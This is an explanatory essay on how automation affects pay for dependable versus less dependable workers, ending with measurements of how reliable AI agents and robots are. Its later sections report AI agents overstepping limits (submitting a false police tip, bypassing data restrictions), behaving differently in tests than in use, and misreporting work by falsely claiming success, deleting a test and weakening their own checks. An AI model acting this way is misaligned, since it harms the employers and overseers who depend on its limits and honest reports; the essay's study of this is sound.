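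None of this measures the reliability of the workers whose jobs the robots took. When the minimum wage rises, a factory can look for workers dependable enough to justify the higher wage, which would improve such workers' chances of a job, or it can buy a machine, which could remove the job. The American study did not track what happened to workers afterwards, so it can't show how often each occurred. Robert Seamans, one of its co-authors, said in NYU Stern's *Minimum Wage Hikes Accelerate the Robot Revolution* that the findings do not mean minimum wages are inherently harmful, and he recommended retraining and other support for workers as firms modernise.

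## What do economic models predict when machines match dependable workers?

A machine that matches a dependable worker limits what an employer will pay that worker. It also lowers the limit for a less dependable colleague, so it does not by itself close the gap between their pay. The gap closes when a machine makes absence or carelessness less costly. If the colleague's limit falls below the lowest wage he can work for, he loses his job and the pay gap becomes an employment gap. Economists' models of automation help explain these results, but they make different predictions about what happens to the work that people keep, and hardly any of the models include reliability.

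### Tasks go to whichever costs less

Most economists start from the task-based model, in which jobs are bundles of tasks and firms give each task to whichever of labour or machines does it more cheaply. Acemoglu and Restrepo (2025), in *Automation and Rent Dissipation*, use a version with this rule:

cost of a task = the lower of (wage ÷ worker's output) and (machine's cost ÷ machine's output)

Suppose a hotel pays a cleaner €13 an hour and she finishes two rooms in that time, so a room costs €6.50. A robot that rents for €12 an hour and finishes one and a half rooms costs €8 a room, so the hotel keeps the cleaner. If the rent falls to €9, the robot costs €6 a room and gets the work. (The numbers in this and the following examples are invented.)

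When machines take over part of a group's work, its members compete for the tasks that remain, which lowers their pay. Economists call this the displacement effect. Machines also cut firms' costs, which makes goods cheaper, so people buy more and firms need more work done in the tasks that machines have not taken over. This is the productivity effect, and it raises pay. If a cleaner costs a hotel €6.50 a room, a robot that costs €6.40 displaces as many cleaners as one that costs €2, but it saves the hotel only ten cents a room, so it does much less to raise anyone's pay.

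If groups of workers do not compete for each other's tasks, and no job pays more than the market rate, a group's average pay changes by

(growth in output − share of the group's work automated) ÷ λ

Here λ (lambda) is a number between 0 and 1 that measures how easily more of one task can make up for less of another. Suppose machines take over 5% of a group's work, total output grows by 2% and λ is 0.5. The group's pay then falls by 6%. In reality some of the displaced workers would move into other groups' tasks, which would reduce the loss and spread part of it to those groups.

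Technology can also create new tasks. *Tasks At Work* (2025), a review of this kind of model, lists new tasks alongside automation and improvements in what workers and machines already do. Autor, Chin and colleagues (2026), in *What Makes New Work Different from More Work?*, argue that new work offsets displacement partly because it creates new kinds of expertise that employers pay extra for.

Automation can reduce the share of national income that goes to workers and still raise their pay. Autor and Kausik (2026) estimate in *Resolving the automation paradox* that the falling labour share accounted for 16% of real wage growth in the United States between 1954 and 2019.

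All this concerns the level of pay. In the basic model, everyone in a group is equally productive, so a reliability premium can't exist. Acemoglu and Restrepo also describe an extension in which one member of a group can be better than another at every task. The wage is then

the group's base wage × any extra pay attached to the job × the worker's own productivity

Reliability fits the last term fairly well, because a dependable person has that advantage at every task. Firms in this extension decide what to automate by comparing costs per unit of work, so having careless people do a task doesn't make firms more likely to automate it. If automation lowers the base wage by 6%, everyone in the group loses 6% and the percentage premium for reliability stays the same, as it did for the two cleaners when a cheap robot arrived.

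### A missed shift that costs $400

This formula fits attendance less well, because the cost of a missed shift may not fall when wages do. Suppose a missed shift costs an employer $400 in refunds and idle colleagues. Worker A turns up for 99% of her shifts and worker B for 90% of his. Averaged over scheduled days, A's absences cost $4 a day and B's cost $40, so A is worth $36 more a day.

Now the employer can rent a machine that is as reliable as A for $120 a day. The most it will pay a person per scheduled day is

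machine's daily cost + (worker's attendance − machine's attendance) × cost of a missed shift

For A the bracket is zero, so the limit is $120. For B it is −0.09, and 0.09 × $400 is $36, so his limit is $84. If we subtract one limit from the other, the machine's cost and its attendance both cancel out:

gap = (A's attendance − B's attendance) × cost of a missed shift

A cheaper or more dependable machine therefore lowers both workers' pay by the same amount and leaves the $36 gap unchanged. The table shows this and other cases, assuming that competition between employers pushes wages up to the limit.

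| | A's daily pay | B's daily pay | Gap |
|---|---|---|---|
| Before the machine | $160 | $124 | $36 |
| A machine as reliable as A costs $120 | $120 | $84 | $36 |
| The same, but B can't accept less than $100 | $120 | no job | none in the wage data |
| The same as the second row, and a standby machine cuts the cost of a missed shift to $40 | $120 | $116.40 | $3.60 |

In the second row A has lost a quarter of her pay, but her percentage premium has grown from 29% to 43% because B's pay has fallen by a larger proportion. A wage regression would therefore show a rising return to reliability even as reliable people got poorer.

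In the third row, B has a wage floor of $100, perhaps because of a minimum wage or because he would be better off on benefits. The employer would pay him at most $84, so he is out of work, and A's reliability now earns her a job instead of a higher wage. The employer stops hiring B once the machine's price falls below $136. If A has the same floor, the employer stops hiring her once the price falls below $100, and reliability then no longer earns anything in that job.

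The standby machine in the last row has the opposite effect on B. It fills in at short notice when someone is absent, which cuts the damage from each absence to $40. B's absences now cost the employer only $3.60 a day more than A's. His limit rises from $84 to $116.40, well above his floor, and he gets his job back. A still earns $120 but has lost nearly all of her advantage over him. Any fixed fee the employer pays to keep the machine ready is the same whoever is on the rota, so it does not affect the gap between them.

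Whether the premium survives therefore depends on the $400 cost of a missed shift. That is more than three times the $120 it costs to have a machine do the shift, most likely because machines are hard to get at short notice. A hotel may be able to rent a robot by the month but not at 7 a.m. on the day a cleaner fails to arrive. As same-day rental becomes easier, the cost of an absence should fall towards the price of a day's rental, or below it if the employer doesn't have to pay the absent worker.

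The same reasoning applies to following instructions, where the failure is a botched task rather than a missed shift. Software that points out the unwashed glasses in time keeps the loss from the mistake small. A machine that washes them as carefully as a person, for less money, lowers the cleaner's pay but doesn't reduce the loss when a person makes a mistake.

Like the incentive model of Bowles and colleagues, the example also assumes that employers can identify dependable people and have to compete for them.

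A machine can also help a weak worker before he fails. In *Automation Experiments and Inequality* (2025), workers do two tasks, and each worker hands one of them to a machine if the machine does it better. The machine sets a minimum standard for that task. Suppose a careful clerk scores 10 at checking stock and 4 with customers, a sociable clerk scores 4 and 8, and a clerk's output is the average of the two scores. The careful clerk leads 7 to 6. If a machine scores 6 at checking, the sociable clerk uses it and catches up at 7. If it scores 12, both clerks use it, and the sociable clerk leads 10 to 8.

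So better machines can first narrow the gap between workers and then widen it in favour of a different trait. Among Finnish men, the premium for extraversion has risen while the premium for conscientiousness has stayed flat. This would fit the prediction, though nobody has shown that machines caused it. The model assumes that each worker has a fixed amount of labour for each task, so the clerks can't use the time they save to serve customers.

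### Jobs that pay more than the market rate

Some employers pay above the market rate to discourage slacking, as efficiency-wage theory describes. This extra pay is the job rent described earlier, which unions, licensing rules and custom can also create. Acemoglu and Restrepo's main argument is that machines tend to take jobs with this extra pay first.

Suppose a hotel pays its night porter $130 a shift because nobody watches him, although he could earn only $100 as a day cleaner. A machine could do either job for $120 a shift. The hotel saves $10 by replacing the porter but keeps its day cleaners, who cost less than the machine. The porter becomes a cleaner and loses $30. The economy is $20 worse off, because it now uses $120 worth of machinery to free a person whose work elsewhere is worth $100.

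In the formula for a group's pay, this adds a further loss:

share of the group's work automated × proportion by which the lost jobs paid more than the group's average

If machines take over 5% of the group's work and those jobs paid 20% above its average, the group's pay falls by another percentage point, so the drop in the earlier example is 7% instead of 6%. Competition spreads part of the displacement effect to other groups, but the group that held the well-paid jobs bears all of this extra loss.

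Acemoglu and Restrepo looked for this effect in American data from 1980 to 2016. If machines remove the best-paid jobs within a group, automation should hurt workers near the bottom of the group least, because they earned no rents, meaning pay above what they could earn elsewhere. The largest losses were between the 70th and 95th percentiles of each group's wages. They also estimated rents in several ways, including from how much pay people lost when laid off and how rarely workers quit. On these measures, the jobs that machines took had paid about 35% more than the workers could earn elsewhere.

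Acemoglu and Restrepo estimate that automation accounted for 52% of the growth in wage inequality between groups over the period, and that lost rents made up about a fifth of that. Cost savings from automation would have raised productivity by 3%, but they calculate that the loss of high-rent jobs cancelled 60% to 90% of the gain.

A reliability premium isn't a rent in this sense if the worker produces more. Acemoglu and Restrepo don't count high pay for specialised skills or extra pay for unpleasant or dangerous work as rents, and the $36 in the attendance example reflects a saving to the employer. But the porter's $30 goes to anyone who holds the post, whether or not they are dependable.

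Hiring may still link rents to the premium for dependability. In the basic model, firms fill the better-paid posts at random, but a real hotel would probably choose its most trustworthy applicant to work alone at the front desk overnight. If so, dependable people earn more partly because they get the posts that pay rents, and they lose the most when machines take those posts. Their losses would reduce the measured premium even if employers valued dependability as much as before. This kind of hiring would also fit the Finnish finding that conscientious men earn more mainly because of the occupations they enter, although those occupations may pay more because they need more skill.

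The result depends on rents not adjusting. If the hotel could cut the porter's pay to $115, he would be cheaper than the machine and would keep his job. But at $115 he might start sleeping through his shift, which is why the hotel paid $130. A camera that caught him sleeping would make the lower wage workable. Cheap monitoring could therefore save his job from automation, but he would lose most of his rent.

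### Removing the hard part of a job, or the easy part

Most machines take over only part of a job. Autor and Thompson argue in *Expertise* (2025) that the effect on pay then depends on whether few people can do that part or anyone can.

Their model assumes that a person who can do one task can also do every easier one. It also assumes that each worker has to do all the tasks in the job that machines don't do, because splitting them between people would be impractical. If a machine takes over the hardest task, more people qualify for the job, employment rises and pay falls. If it takes over the easy tasks, the job becomes harder on average, fewer people qualify and pay rises.

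Autor and Thompson illustrate this with two kinds of clerk whose routine work computers took over. Accounting clerks no longer did simple bookkeeping but still solved problems. Inventory clerks no longer checked records and prices, which had been the demanding part of their job, but still counted and stocked goods.

| United States | Workers, 1980 | Workers, 2018 | Real hourly pay, 1980 | Real hourly pay, 2018 |
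|---|---|---|---|---|
| Bookkeeping and accounting clerks | 1.62 million | 1.11 million | $13.07 | $18.17 |
| Stock and inventory clerks | 0.54 million | 1.48 million | $14.30 | $12.43 |

Two occupations are too few to prove a theory, and online shopping probably created many of the new stock jobs. But Autor and Thompson found the same pattern across 303 occupations. Pay rose and employment fell, relative to other jobs, in occupations that came to require more expertise, and the reverse happened in those that came to require less. Separately from this effect, occupations left with fewer tasks also lost workers.

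Autor and Thompson's hierarchy of expertise leaves out reliability. They assume that practically every adult can do generic tasks, such as boxing light items or greeting customers, and they don't distinguish people who do these tasks every day from people who do them only when they feel like it. Their measure of expertise counts words that are rare in ordinary English and typical of one field, so a word such as "reliable", which appears in writing on every subject, would add little to it.

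The reasoning can still apply if some jobs are open only to people whom employers trust. Take a shop assistant who serves customers and also handles the cash. The owner rejects any applicant who might steal, and the scarcity of honest applicants raises their pay. If customers start paying by card at a machine, the owner can hire almost anyone, and the honest assistants lose that extra pay. If machines instead take over the serving and leave one person with the keys, the alarm code and the safe, the owner would need somebody more trustworthy than before, and would probably hire fewer people at higher pay.

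What happened to inventory clerks is a warning for low-credential workers in particular. A job can become easier to get and add workers quickly while its pay falls, and dependable people already doing it gain nothing from the extra vacancies.

### When the remaining work becomes more valuable

Gans and Goldfarb (2026), in *O-Ring Automation*, reach a more hopeful result for people who keep part of their job. They apply Kremer's O-ring theory to the tasks of a single worker who divides a fixed number of hours among them. When a machine takes over one task, the worker has more time for the rest and does them better.

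The economist Alex Imas, in *How Will AI-driven Automation Actually Affect Jobs?*, works through the algebra. The quality of each task is the worker's productivity multiplied by the hours spent on it, and output is all the qualities multiplied together. Suppose a worker has four tasks and eight hours, so each task gets two hours. A machine takes one task, and the other three get two hours and forty minutes each. Their quality rises by a third, and since 1.33 × 1.33 × 1.33 is about 2.4, output more than doubles if the machine does its task as well as the worker did. Even a machine that did it only half as well would raise output by 19%. The general condition is

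machine's quality ÷ worker's old quality > (tasks left ÷ all tasks)^(tasks left ÷ tasks automated)

which in this case is 0.75³, or 42%.

Worker pay typically rises with output in this model. The gain depends on the assumption that more time always improves the work. That is reasonable for a lawyer preparing an argument, but a bath that is clean after ten minutes gets no cleaner with another five. The hotel would therefore use the freed time to give each cleaner more rooms, which carries the same risk to jobs as when tracking software raised the pace of work.

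Gans and Goldfarb treat quality as a property of each task that rises with the time spent on it, but attendance is a trait of the whole worker. If she stays home, the quality of all her remaining tasks is zero and the machine's part of the work is wasted too. Suppose a machine doubles the value that depends on each person's shift, so that a missed shift costs $800 instead of $400. A's advantage over B also doubles, from $36 to $72 a day. A machine that needs a person beside it makes her attendance more valuable, as in Kremer's crews.

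This protection may be weak in many jobs open to people without degrees, because those jobs often consist of only a few tasks. Imas compares spending $10 million to automate one of a worker's twenty tasks with spending the same sum to automate a worker's only remaining task. The firm still has to employ the first worker for the other nineteen tasks, but it saves the second worker's whole wage. He therefore worries more about truck drivers and warehouse staff than about management consultants, although consultants score higher on the usual measures of exposure to AI. A long-distance driver's dependability is worth nothing to the haulier once the truck no longer needs anyone in the cab.

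The change may also come abruptly. Gans and Goldfarb find that firms may have to automate several tasks together, even if the machines improve gradually. In *The Last Ten Per Cent*, Gans adds that pay becomes harder to predict once full automation is a realistic option, because the worker may be contributing more while the firm's alternative also improves. In the attendance example, a missed shift costs more each year while the price of a replacement machine keeps falling. A's premium over B would grow while both wages fell, until the employer had no reason to hire either.

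*Chaining Tasks, Redefining Work* (Demirer, Horton and colleagues, 2026) models production as a sequence of steps and shows that a firm may give AI a step that a person does better because AI also does the neighbouring steps. Suppose a clerk can check an order for $8 and an AI system can do an equally good check for $12. If passing the order to the clerk and back costs $3 each way, the clerk's check costs $14 in total, so the firm will use the AI system. Consistent with the model, AI was more likely to do a step in the paper's data when it also did the steps next to it. A dependable person in the middle of an automated process is therefore in a weaker position than one at the end.

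Employers can also redesign jobs around the tasks left to people. In *Endogenous Task Bundling, Skills and Automation*, Gans shows that a skill that used to determine pay can stop affecting it altogether, while one that had no effect becomes the main skill employers reward. An insurer that once paid for accurate, uninterrupted data entry might now pay for calming angry customers and hardly reward the patience that data entry required.

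### Lower requirements for everyone

*Task-Specific Technical Change and Comparative Advantage* (Althoff and Reichardt, 2026) gives the most favourable forecast for low-paid workers. In its model, AI can replace workers, speed them up, or lower the skill a task requires, which the paper calls simplification. Workers with less skill than a task requires are less productive, and the loss grows with the square of the shortfall. For example, if a worker two steps short on a seven-step scale loses 33% of her productivity, lowering the requirement by one step reduces the loss to 10%. Workers who already met the requirement gain nothing from the change.

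Althoff and Reichardt used the careers of Americans in a survey that began in 1979 to estimate how skills affect pay. They then asked several large language models how far AI could replace people, save time or lower the skill requirements in 19,530 tasks. In their middle scenario for AI progress, average wages rise by 28%, and the ratio of wages at the 90th percentile to wages at the 10th falls by 24%. Lower skill requirements account for most of the fall in the ratio, while replacement and time savings account for most of the average gain.

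These figures assume that everybody uses AI. People with fewer skills have been slower to adopt it, and when Althoff and Reichardt included the cost of adoption, the ratio still fell by 15% but the average gain shrank to 0.3%. The prediction that inequality falls is thus much more robust than the prediction that people get richer. Their earlier draft, from November 2025, reported that generative AI and AI robots have different effects on the labour market. The forecasts above leave out robots, which matter more than generative AI for a hotel cleaner.

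Some evidence suggests that simplification is happening. Job advertisements in the occupations that the model predicts AI will simplify most have used less specialised language since 2022. But the language may also have changed because employers are hiring for different positions under the same job title.

Reliability isn't one of the model's five skills, which are manual, mathematical, social, technical and verbal. The measure of social skills partly captures reliability, though, because it includes a questionnaire about whether people think they control what happens to them. Bowles and colleagues counted that belief among the traits that make people work harder. Time management is also among the skills that AI simplifies most, according to the language models' ratings. Software that plans the day and sends reminders could narrow the gap between disorganised and organised workers and so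 reduce the premium for being organised, but it wouldn't make anyone turn up for work.

Simplification could help dependable people without degrees. If AI lets more people do an office job, employers may have to choose among them by something other than technical skill, and a record of steady work is an obvious candidate. In the Finnish data, the return to conscientiousness was larger in higher-status occupations, so a dependable cleaner who moved into one might earn more from the same habits. But others could move too, and Althoff and Reichardt find that the occupations that gain the most workers are often those whose relative pay falls the most.

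The model explains little about who gets a job at all. Its workers choose between occupations each year and are never unemployed, and Althoff and Reichardt estimated it only from people who were never without a job for more than 18 months. This leaves out many of the workers whom employers consider unreliable. In Acemoglu and Restrepo's model, wages likewise adjust until everyone has work. Neither model allows for Worker B, whom the employer won't hire at $100, so both could be right about wages and still miss the main loss to less dependable people. Early employment data can't yet fill this gap. *Young Workers in Jobs Exposed to Generative Artificial Intelligence* (Meng and Chen, 2026) found weaker employment among the youngest workers in exposed jobs but could not establish that AI was the cause.

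## How dependable are AI agents and robots today?

The attendance example in the last section assumed a machine as reliable as the better of two workers. Real machines come close to that only in some jobs. By late 2026, the best AI models answered short, clear questions correctly more often than people did on the same test, and software needs no sleep or sick leave. Agents were much less dependable in long jobs, in work that requires looking carefully, and in situations where they should have stopped. Most robots still struggle in places that people haven't arranged for them.

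### Comparing a machine with a worker

Suppose a hotel chain gives an AI agent the refund requests that a clerk used to handle. A manager would have judged the clerk by several standards, and each has a counterpart for the agent.

| What the manager wants | Measure for a machine |
|---|---|
| The refund is right | Success on one attempt: the share of tasks it gets right at the first try |
| The refund is right every time | Consistency: the share of tasks it gets right on every one of several tries |
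| Nobody pays out more than €200 without a signature | Compliance: the share of tasks it finishes without breaking a stated limit |
| Someone asks when a booking is missing | Whether it can tell which of its answers are doubtful, and stops |
| Someone is at the desk | Uptime: the share of scheduled hours in which it works |

Most published scores for AI agents are average success rates, which don't show whether the failures are predictable. A hotel's agent might get 90% of refunds right. If the other 10% are always the requests written in Finnish, the hotel can send those to a person. If the mistakes fall at random, the hotel has to check every refund or accept the losses.

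Rabanser, Kapoor and colleagues (2026), in *Towards a Science of AI Agent Reliability*, borrowed from aviation and nuclear engineering to measure these differences. They score consistency separately from ability:

consistency = average over all tasks of (2 × success rate − 1)²

An agent that gets a task right on every run scores 1 for that task, one that gets it right 80% of the time scores 0.36, and one that gets it right half the time scores 0. An agent that fails every time also scores 1, because its results are just as predictable, so an employer needs to know the success rate too.

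### Easy questions, asked sixteen times

The most recent measurements of consistency come from *Humanity's First Exam* (Kelly, Kementsietsidis and colleagues, 2026), for which Google researchers wrote 544 questions that most people find easy. One question is how many coffee mugs at the front of a picture have no steam rising from them. The questions come in families of four, an original and three close variants. Each of 18 AI models answered every question six times, and the researchers used the answers to calculate how often a model would be right on all four of four tries at a question, and on all sixteen tries across a family, four at each question.

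| Model | One try | Four tries at one question | Sixteen tries across a family |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-6.2 Astra (OpenAI) | 97.8% | 97.5% | 92.4% |
| Gemini 4 Neon (Google) | 96.8% | 95.6% | 85.8% |
| Claude Fable 5.2 (Anthropic) | 93.4% | 91.5% | 73.7% |
| Claude Opus 5.5 (Anthropic) | 91.2% | 87.8% | 63.0% |
| GPT-6 Luna (OpenAI) | 74.8% | 60.9% | 25.6% |
| Gemini 3.5 Flash-Lite (Google) | 68.7% | 52.6% | 18.6% |

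The five best models scored between 96% and 98% on one try and averaged 86% over sixteen tries. Claude Opus 5.5 trailed GPT-6.2 Astra by under seven points on a single try and by 29 points when every answer had to be right. The two models at the bottom of the table are small and fast, and such models generally cost less to run. A firm that replaces a low-paid clerk to save money has a reason to choose a cheap model, so the gap between the top and bottom models could matter a lot for low-paid work.

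GPT-6.2 Astra answered 92.4% of questions correctly on all sixteen tries, with an overall error rate of 2.2%. If its mistakes had fallen at random, that figure would have been only 70%. Instead, it got a few questions wrong nearly every time and almost always got the others right. Across all 18 models, about half of the shortfall from 100% came from questions a model always got wrong and half from questions it sometimes got right.

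A worker who always makes the same mistake is easier to manage than one who makes unpredictable ones, because the boss can give that task to somebody else. This helps less with AI models. Kelly and colleagues found that a model's failure on one question only weakly predicted failure on near-copies of it. In most groups of four near-copies where a leading model made a mistake, it did so on only one question and solved the other three on every try. A hotel that catches an agent miscounting the towels in one photograph therefore learns little about whether it will miscount them in the next.

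The models are weakest at interpreting images. Misread images accounted for about 73% of wrong answers, mostly because a model misjudged a position or direction or miscounted objects. Letting Gemini 4 Carbon, another Google model, reason for longer raised its sixteen-try score on arithmetic and rule-following from 55% to 97.5%, but only from 67% to 70% on images. Many low-credential jobs depend on seeing accurately, for tasks such as stocking shelves, sorting parcels and checking a room.

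These figures make the models look worse than they would in ordinary use, because the researchers kept only questions that at least one of several earlier models had got wrong.

### How people did on the same questions

Four people answered each original question with pen and paper, without a calculator or the internet, usually in a minute or two. On the questions kept for the final test, 90.8% of their individual answers were right, a slightly lower share than for any of the twelve best models. All four people were right on 86 of the 136 original questions (63%), while GPT-6.2 Astra got 97.5% of all the questions right in all four tries.

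The choice of questions favoured people, because the researchers removed any question that fewer than three of the four people solved. Before that, people were right 80.3% of the time. But results from four different people don't show how consistent one person would be over four tries, and a clerk who does a task every day would probably make fewer mistakes than someone who does it once. The test is therefore good evidence that the leading models match an ordinary person on short tasks, but weaker evidence that they match a practised one.

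People and models also made mistakes on different kinds of questions. People were least accurate at following rules and at reasoning (76% and 77%) and most accurate with images (84%), while the models scored highest on rules and arithmetic (98%) and lowest on images (83%). The two sets of percentages cover different questions, so only the order is comparable. When asked to list the capital letters in a sentence, three of the four people left one out or added one. People make the same kind of mistake when copying reference numbers from one form to another, and a machine's consistency is worth most in this kind of work.

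### The same job on another day

Doing a job is harder than answering a question. Rabanser and colleagues tested agents that had to act, using 15 models released between early 2024 and mid-2026. In the GAIA tasks, agents look things up on the web and work with files. In τ-bench, which simulates customer service, they talk to a customer, consult a database, and change bookings or pay refunds. The researchers ran each task five times, then reworded the instructions, made the agents' tools fail a fifth of the time, and changed the format of the data.

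AI agents' overall reliability rose only a little over two years of new models. It improved moderately in customer service and hardly at all on the GAIA benchmark. Agents often failed at tasks they had completed on another run. Even when they succeeded, they tended to do the steps in a different order each time, which makes their work harder to audit.

The agents coped well with broken tools but were more sensitive to changes in wording. Some did worse when "cancel my subscription" became "end my plan", a difference that a human clerk would hardly notice. This matters because customers and managers don't phrase requests the way they are phrased in tests.

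Rabanser and colleagues found that larger models were often no more consistent than small ones, and sometimes less. Kelly and colleagues found that small models did much worse, but they counted only correct answers, whereas Rabanser and colleagues also count a model as consistent if it fails every time. Rabanser and colleagues suggest that a larger model has more ways of solving a problem and so varies more from run to run.

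The newest models Rabanser and colleagues tested, such as GPT-5.5 and Claude Opus 4.7, are older than the leaders in the table above, so current agents may be more reliable. Other researchers had found errors, such as a wrong answer in the key, in 24 of the 50 airline tasks in τ-bench, so Rabanser and colleagues used only the other 26. Agents scored significantly higher on the corrected set, so some of their apparent unreliability came from errors in the test.

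### Small errors in long jobs

A refund takes a handful of steps, but reconciling a month of bookings takes hundreds. If a job fails whenever one step goes wrong, and each step is as risky as the next, then

chance of finishing correctly = (chance of getting one step right)^(number of steps)

This is Kremer's arithmetic for a crew, with steps in the place of people.

| Each step right | 10 steps | 50 steps | 200 steps |
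|---|---|---|---|
| 95% | 60% | 8% | almost never |
| 99% | 90% | 61% | 13% |
| 99.9% | 99% | 95% | 82% |

An agent that gets 99% of steps right looks excellent in a short trial but fails two times in five on a 50-step job. At 99.9%, it fails one time in twenty.

The formula assumes that nobody catches and repairs mistakes. If the agent, or someone watching it, repairs nine mistakes out of ten, 99% reliability per step works as well as 99.9%, and success on the 50-step job rises from 61% to 95%. People often repair their own mistakes, as when a cleaner who forgot the towels sees the empty rail on her way out and goes back.

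In *How Fast Do Agents Rot?*, Mittal (2026) tested whether agents behave as the formula predicts. He gave nine models tasks of different lengths, such as keeping several account balances up to date or following a series of clues that each lead to the next. In 28 of the 36 combinations of model and task, the success rate fell with length roughly as the formula predicts. In the other eight, it stayed nearly perfect up to a certain length and then collapsed.

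On the chain of clues, seven of the nine models succeeded every time with two steps, but none succeeded more than a third of the time with sixteen. Qwen2.5-72B succeeded every time with four steps, 87% of the time with eight, and only 13% of the time with sixteen. An employer who had tested it only on four-step jobs would not have seen this decline.

The agents also got worse as a job went on. In long jobs they got 58% of steps right in the first third and 44% in the last third, and they rarely recovered after a mistake. Later steps build on earlier ones, so a wrong balance on line three makes everything below it wrong. When Mittal gave the models only a shortened record of earlier steps, to reduce how much they had to process, their success fell faster. His models are old or small, so the percentages don't show how well the best agents of late 2026 perform. A better model should manage longer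 jobs before its accuracy drops, but it will still drop unless the model also catches its own mistakes.

Models can also lose track of their place in a long text. In *Staying on Task* (2026), the best model's accuracy on a series of small problems fell from 91% to 55% as the text grew from about 4,000 tokens (short pieces of words) to 128,000. The models could generally solve the individual problems, but they would, for example, correctly sort the wrong list.

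The best evidence on how well AI agents do whole paid jobs is the Remote Labor Index, which the Center for AI Safety built with Scale Labs. According to Epoch AI's *Remote Labor Index*, it contains 240 freelance projects from 23 fields, such as architecture, video animation and software, representing over 6,000 hours of professional work, or about 25 hours a project. According to the Center for AI Safety's *A Significant Increase in Digital Labor Automation*, human evaluators compare the agent's work with what a paid professional delivered. The score is the share of projects where the agent's work is at least as good.

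When the index began, the best agent scored 2.5%. The Decoder, a technology news site, reported that Claude Fable 5 reached 16.1% eight months later, about double the next model's score. Newer models have come out since, but on these results a client would still have preferred the professional's work on about five projects out of six. The index measures ability as well as reliability, because some projects may be beyond an agent however often it tries. Its projects also don't resemble most low-credential jobs. The results do show that a 25-hour job is much harder for agents than a one-minute question.

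Machines' mistakes keep human pay higher than it would otherwise be. Suppose, with invented numbers, that an agent handles 100 refunds a day for €20, a careful clerk gets one of them wrong, a careless clerk gets four wrong, and each mistake costs the hotel €10. As with missed shifts, the hotel will pay a clerk at most the agent's €20, adding €10 for each mistake fewer than the agent makes and subtracting €10 for each one more.

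| Agent's mistakes a day | Limit for careful clerk | Limit for careless clerk |
|---|---|---|
| 10 | €110 | €80 |
| 8 | €90 | €60 |
| 2 | €30 | €0 |

The gap between the two clerks stays at €30, just as the gap between Workers A and B stayed at $36. But with a minimum wage of €75 a day, the hotel would hire either clerk when the agent makes ten mistakes, only the careful one when it makes eight, and neither when it makes two. Because the agent costs €20 in every case, better consistency alone can put people out of work.

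### When the right thing to do is stop

Following instructions means respecting limits as well as reaching goals. Suppose a hotel tells a cleaner to finish fourteen rooms by three and never to enter a room with a "do not disturb" sign. If one door still has the sign at half past two, a dependable cleaner skips that room and tells her supervisor that she has done thirteen, while an agent that attends only to the goal enters the room to finish all fourteen.

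Anthropic's *Investigating unintended model actions in our evaluations and internal use* (2026) describes unintended actions by its model Claude. During tests and everyday internal use, Claude submitted a sensitive form on a real website when it should not have, and bypassed restrictions on data it had no permission to access. Some of the websites involved belonged to US government agencies. Anthropic judged that the cases had little real-world effect.

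Anthropic calls most of this behaviour "persistence". Fortune's *After Anthropic's Claude AI submits a false tip* (2026) quotes the company as saying that when Claude cannot finish a task as given, it "works around a restriction instead of stopping". In the case behind the headline, a small model, Claude Haiku 4.5, was assigned to invent and carry out example tasks on randomly chosen web pages. In July, it filled in a form on a Philadelphia police site to say that it might have information about an unsolved murder. The tip was marked as spam in the site's records, and nobody forwarded it to detectives. The police heard about it only when Anthropic told them in October.

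Employers value persistence, but a good employee also knows when to give up and report back, and an agent can persist without knowing this. Anthropic says it is changing its training to make agents less likely to overstep. Its examples are cases it found and chose to describe, so we can't tell from them how often this happens.

Rabanser and colleagues measured how often AI agents broke simpler rules in airline customer-service tests. The agents had to verify customers' identities, refuse unauthorised changes, charge the right amounts, and resist customers who tried to get around the airline's policy. The newest models broke these rules much less often than older ones, and serious breaches were rare. The most common failure was a wrong charge or refund. A language model checked the agents' compliance, which adds some error to the results.

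Tests may make agents look less obedient than they are in real use. *Eval-production behavior gaps in agent safety and the role of eval-awareness* (Hsu and Arnesen, 2026) compared how six models responded to warnings, restrictions and obstacles in safety tests and in similar situations during real use. All six did better in real use. Telling an agent that it was in a test made no significant difference, but telling it what the test was for changed the results a great deal, improving them if the description was right and worsening them if it was wrong. So an agent's obedience depends partly on how it interprets the purpose of its task, and a badly written instruction can make it less obedient. Hsu and Arnesen work at OpenAI, which sells agents but also has an interest in knowing where its tests mislead.

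Employers also want to be able to trust an agent's report that a task is finished. *Measuring coding agent misalignment in the wild* (Zhang, 2026) examined about 8,600 real sessions in which AI agents helped to write software. Agents made seriously false or misleading claims of success in 1.8% of the sessions in a public collection, and in 0.1% of those at Zhang's own organisation, Transluce. One agent reported that it had converted a set of tests, but it had deleted a test that it could not convert. In a similar share of the public sessions, agents weakened the checks on their own work without permission.

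A firm that ran 1,000 sessions a day would get 18 seriously misleading reports a day at the higher rate and one at the lower. The two collections differ in their users, tasks and models, so comparing them doesn't show why the rates differ. The count also leaves out milder exaggeration.

A mistake does less harm if the worker flags it as doubtful. Rabanser and colleagues asked agents, after each task, how confident they were. An agent is well calibrated if it is right 80% of the time when it says it is 80% sure, and recent models have become much better at this. But calibration alone doesn't show which answers are wrong. An agent that gets four refunds in five right and reports 80% confidence in each is perfectly calibrated, yet the manager can't tell which fifth to check. Recent models have generally become better at picking out their own failures in customer service but not on GAIA, where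 some of the newest have become worse.

Kelly and colleagues found that when Anthropic's models were wrong, they expressed doubt or offered an alternative answer in 39% of cases, compared with 14% for Google's models and 7% for OpenAI's. Models from every company rarely declined to give a definite answer. The researchers didn't count how often models expressed doubt when they were right, so a cautious tone may not be a good sign that an answer is wrong.

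### Hours in service

Machines' clearest advantage over people is attendance. A full-time employee works about 40 of the 168 hours in a week. A machine in service for only 60% of the week works 101 hours, as many as two and a half people, and it can work nights. The advantage shrinks when the work must be done at a particular time and place. Hotel rooms need cleaning between checkout at 11 a.m. and check-in at 3 p.m., so a cleaning robot would stand idle for the other twenty hours of the day.

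For a robot, attendance depends on repairs as well as breakdowns:

uptime = hours between breakdowns ÷ (hours between breakdowns + hours to repair)

A robot that runs for 200 hours and takes two hours to fix has an uptime of 99%, the same as Worker A's attendance in the earlier example. If the engineer has to come from another city and the repair takes two days, uptime falls to 81%, which is worse than Worker B's 90%. (The robot figures here and below are invented.)

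A robot can also have high uptime and still need a lot of help. Suppose a sorting robot handles 300 parcels an hour and gets stuck on one in a hundred. Somebody has to free it three times an hour, and if that takes two minutes each time, one person can look after ten robots at most. If it gets stuck on one parcel in a thousand, that person can look after up to a hundred. A seller could truthfully quote the same uptime for both robots, so a buyer also needs to know how often people have to intervene.

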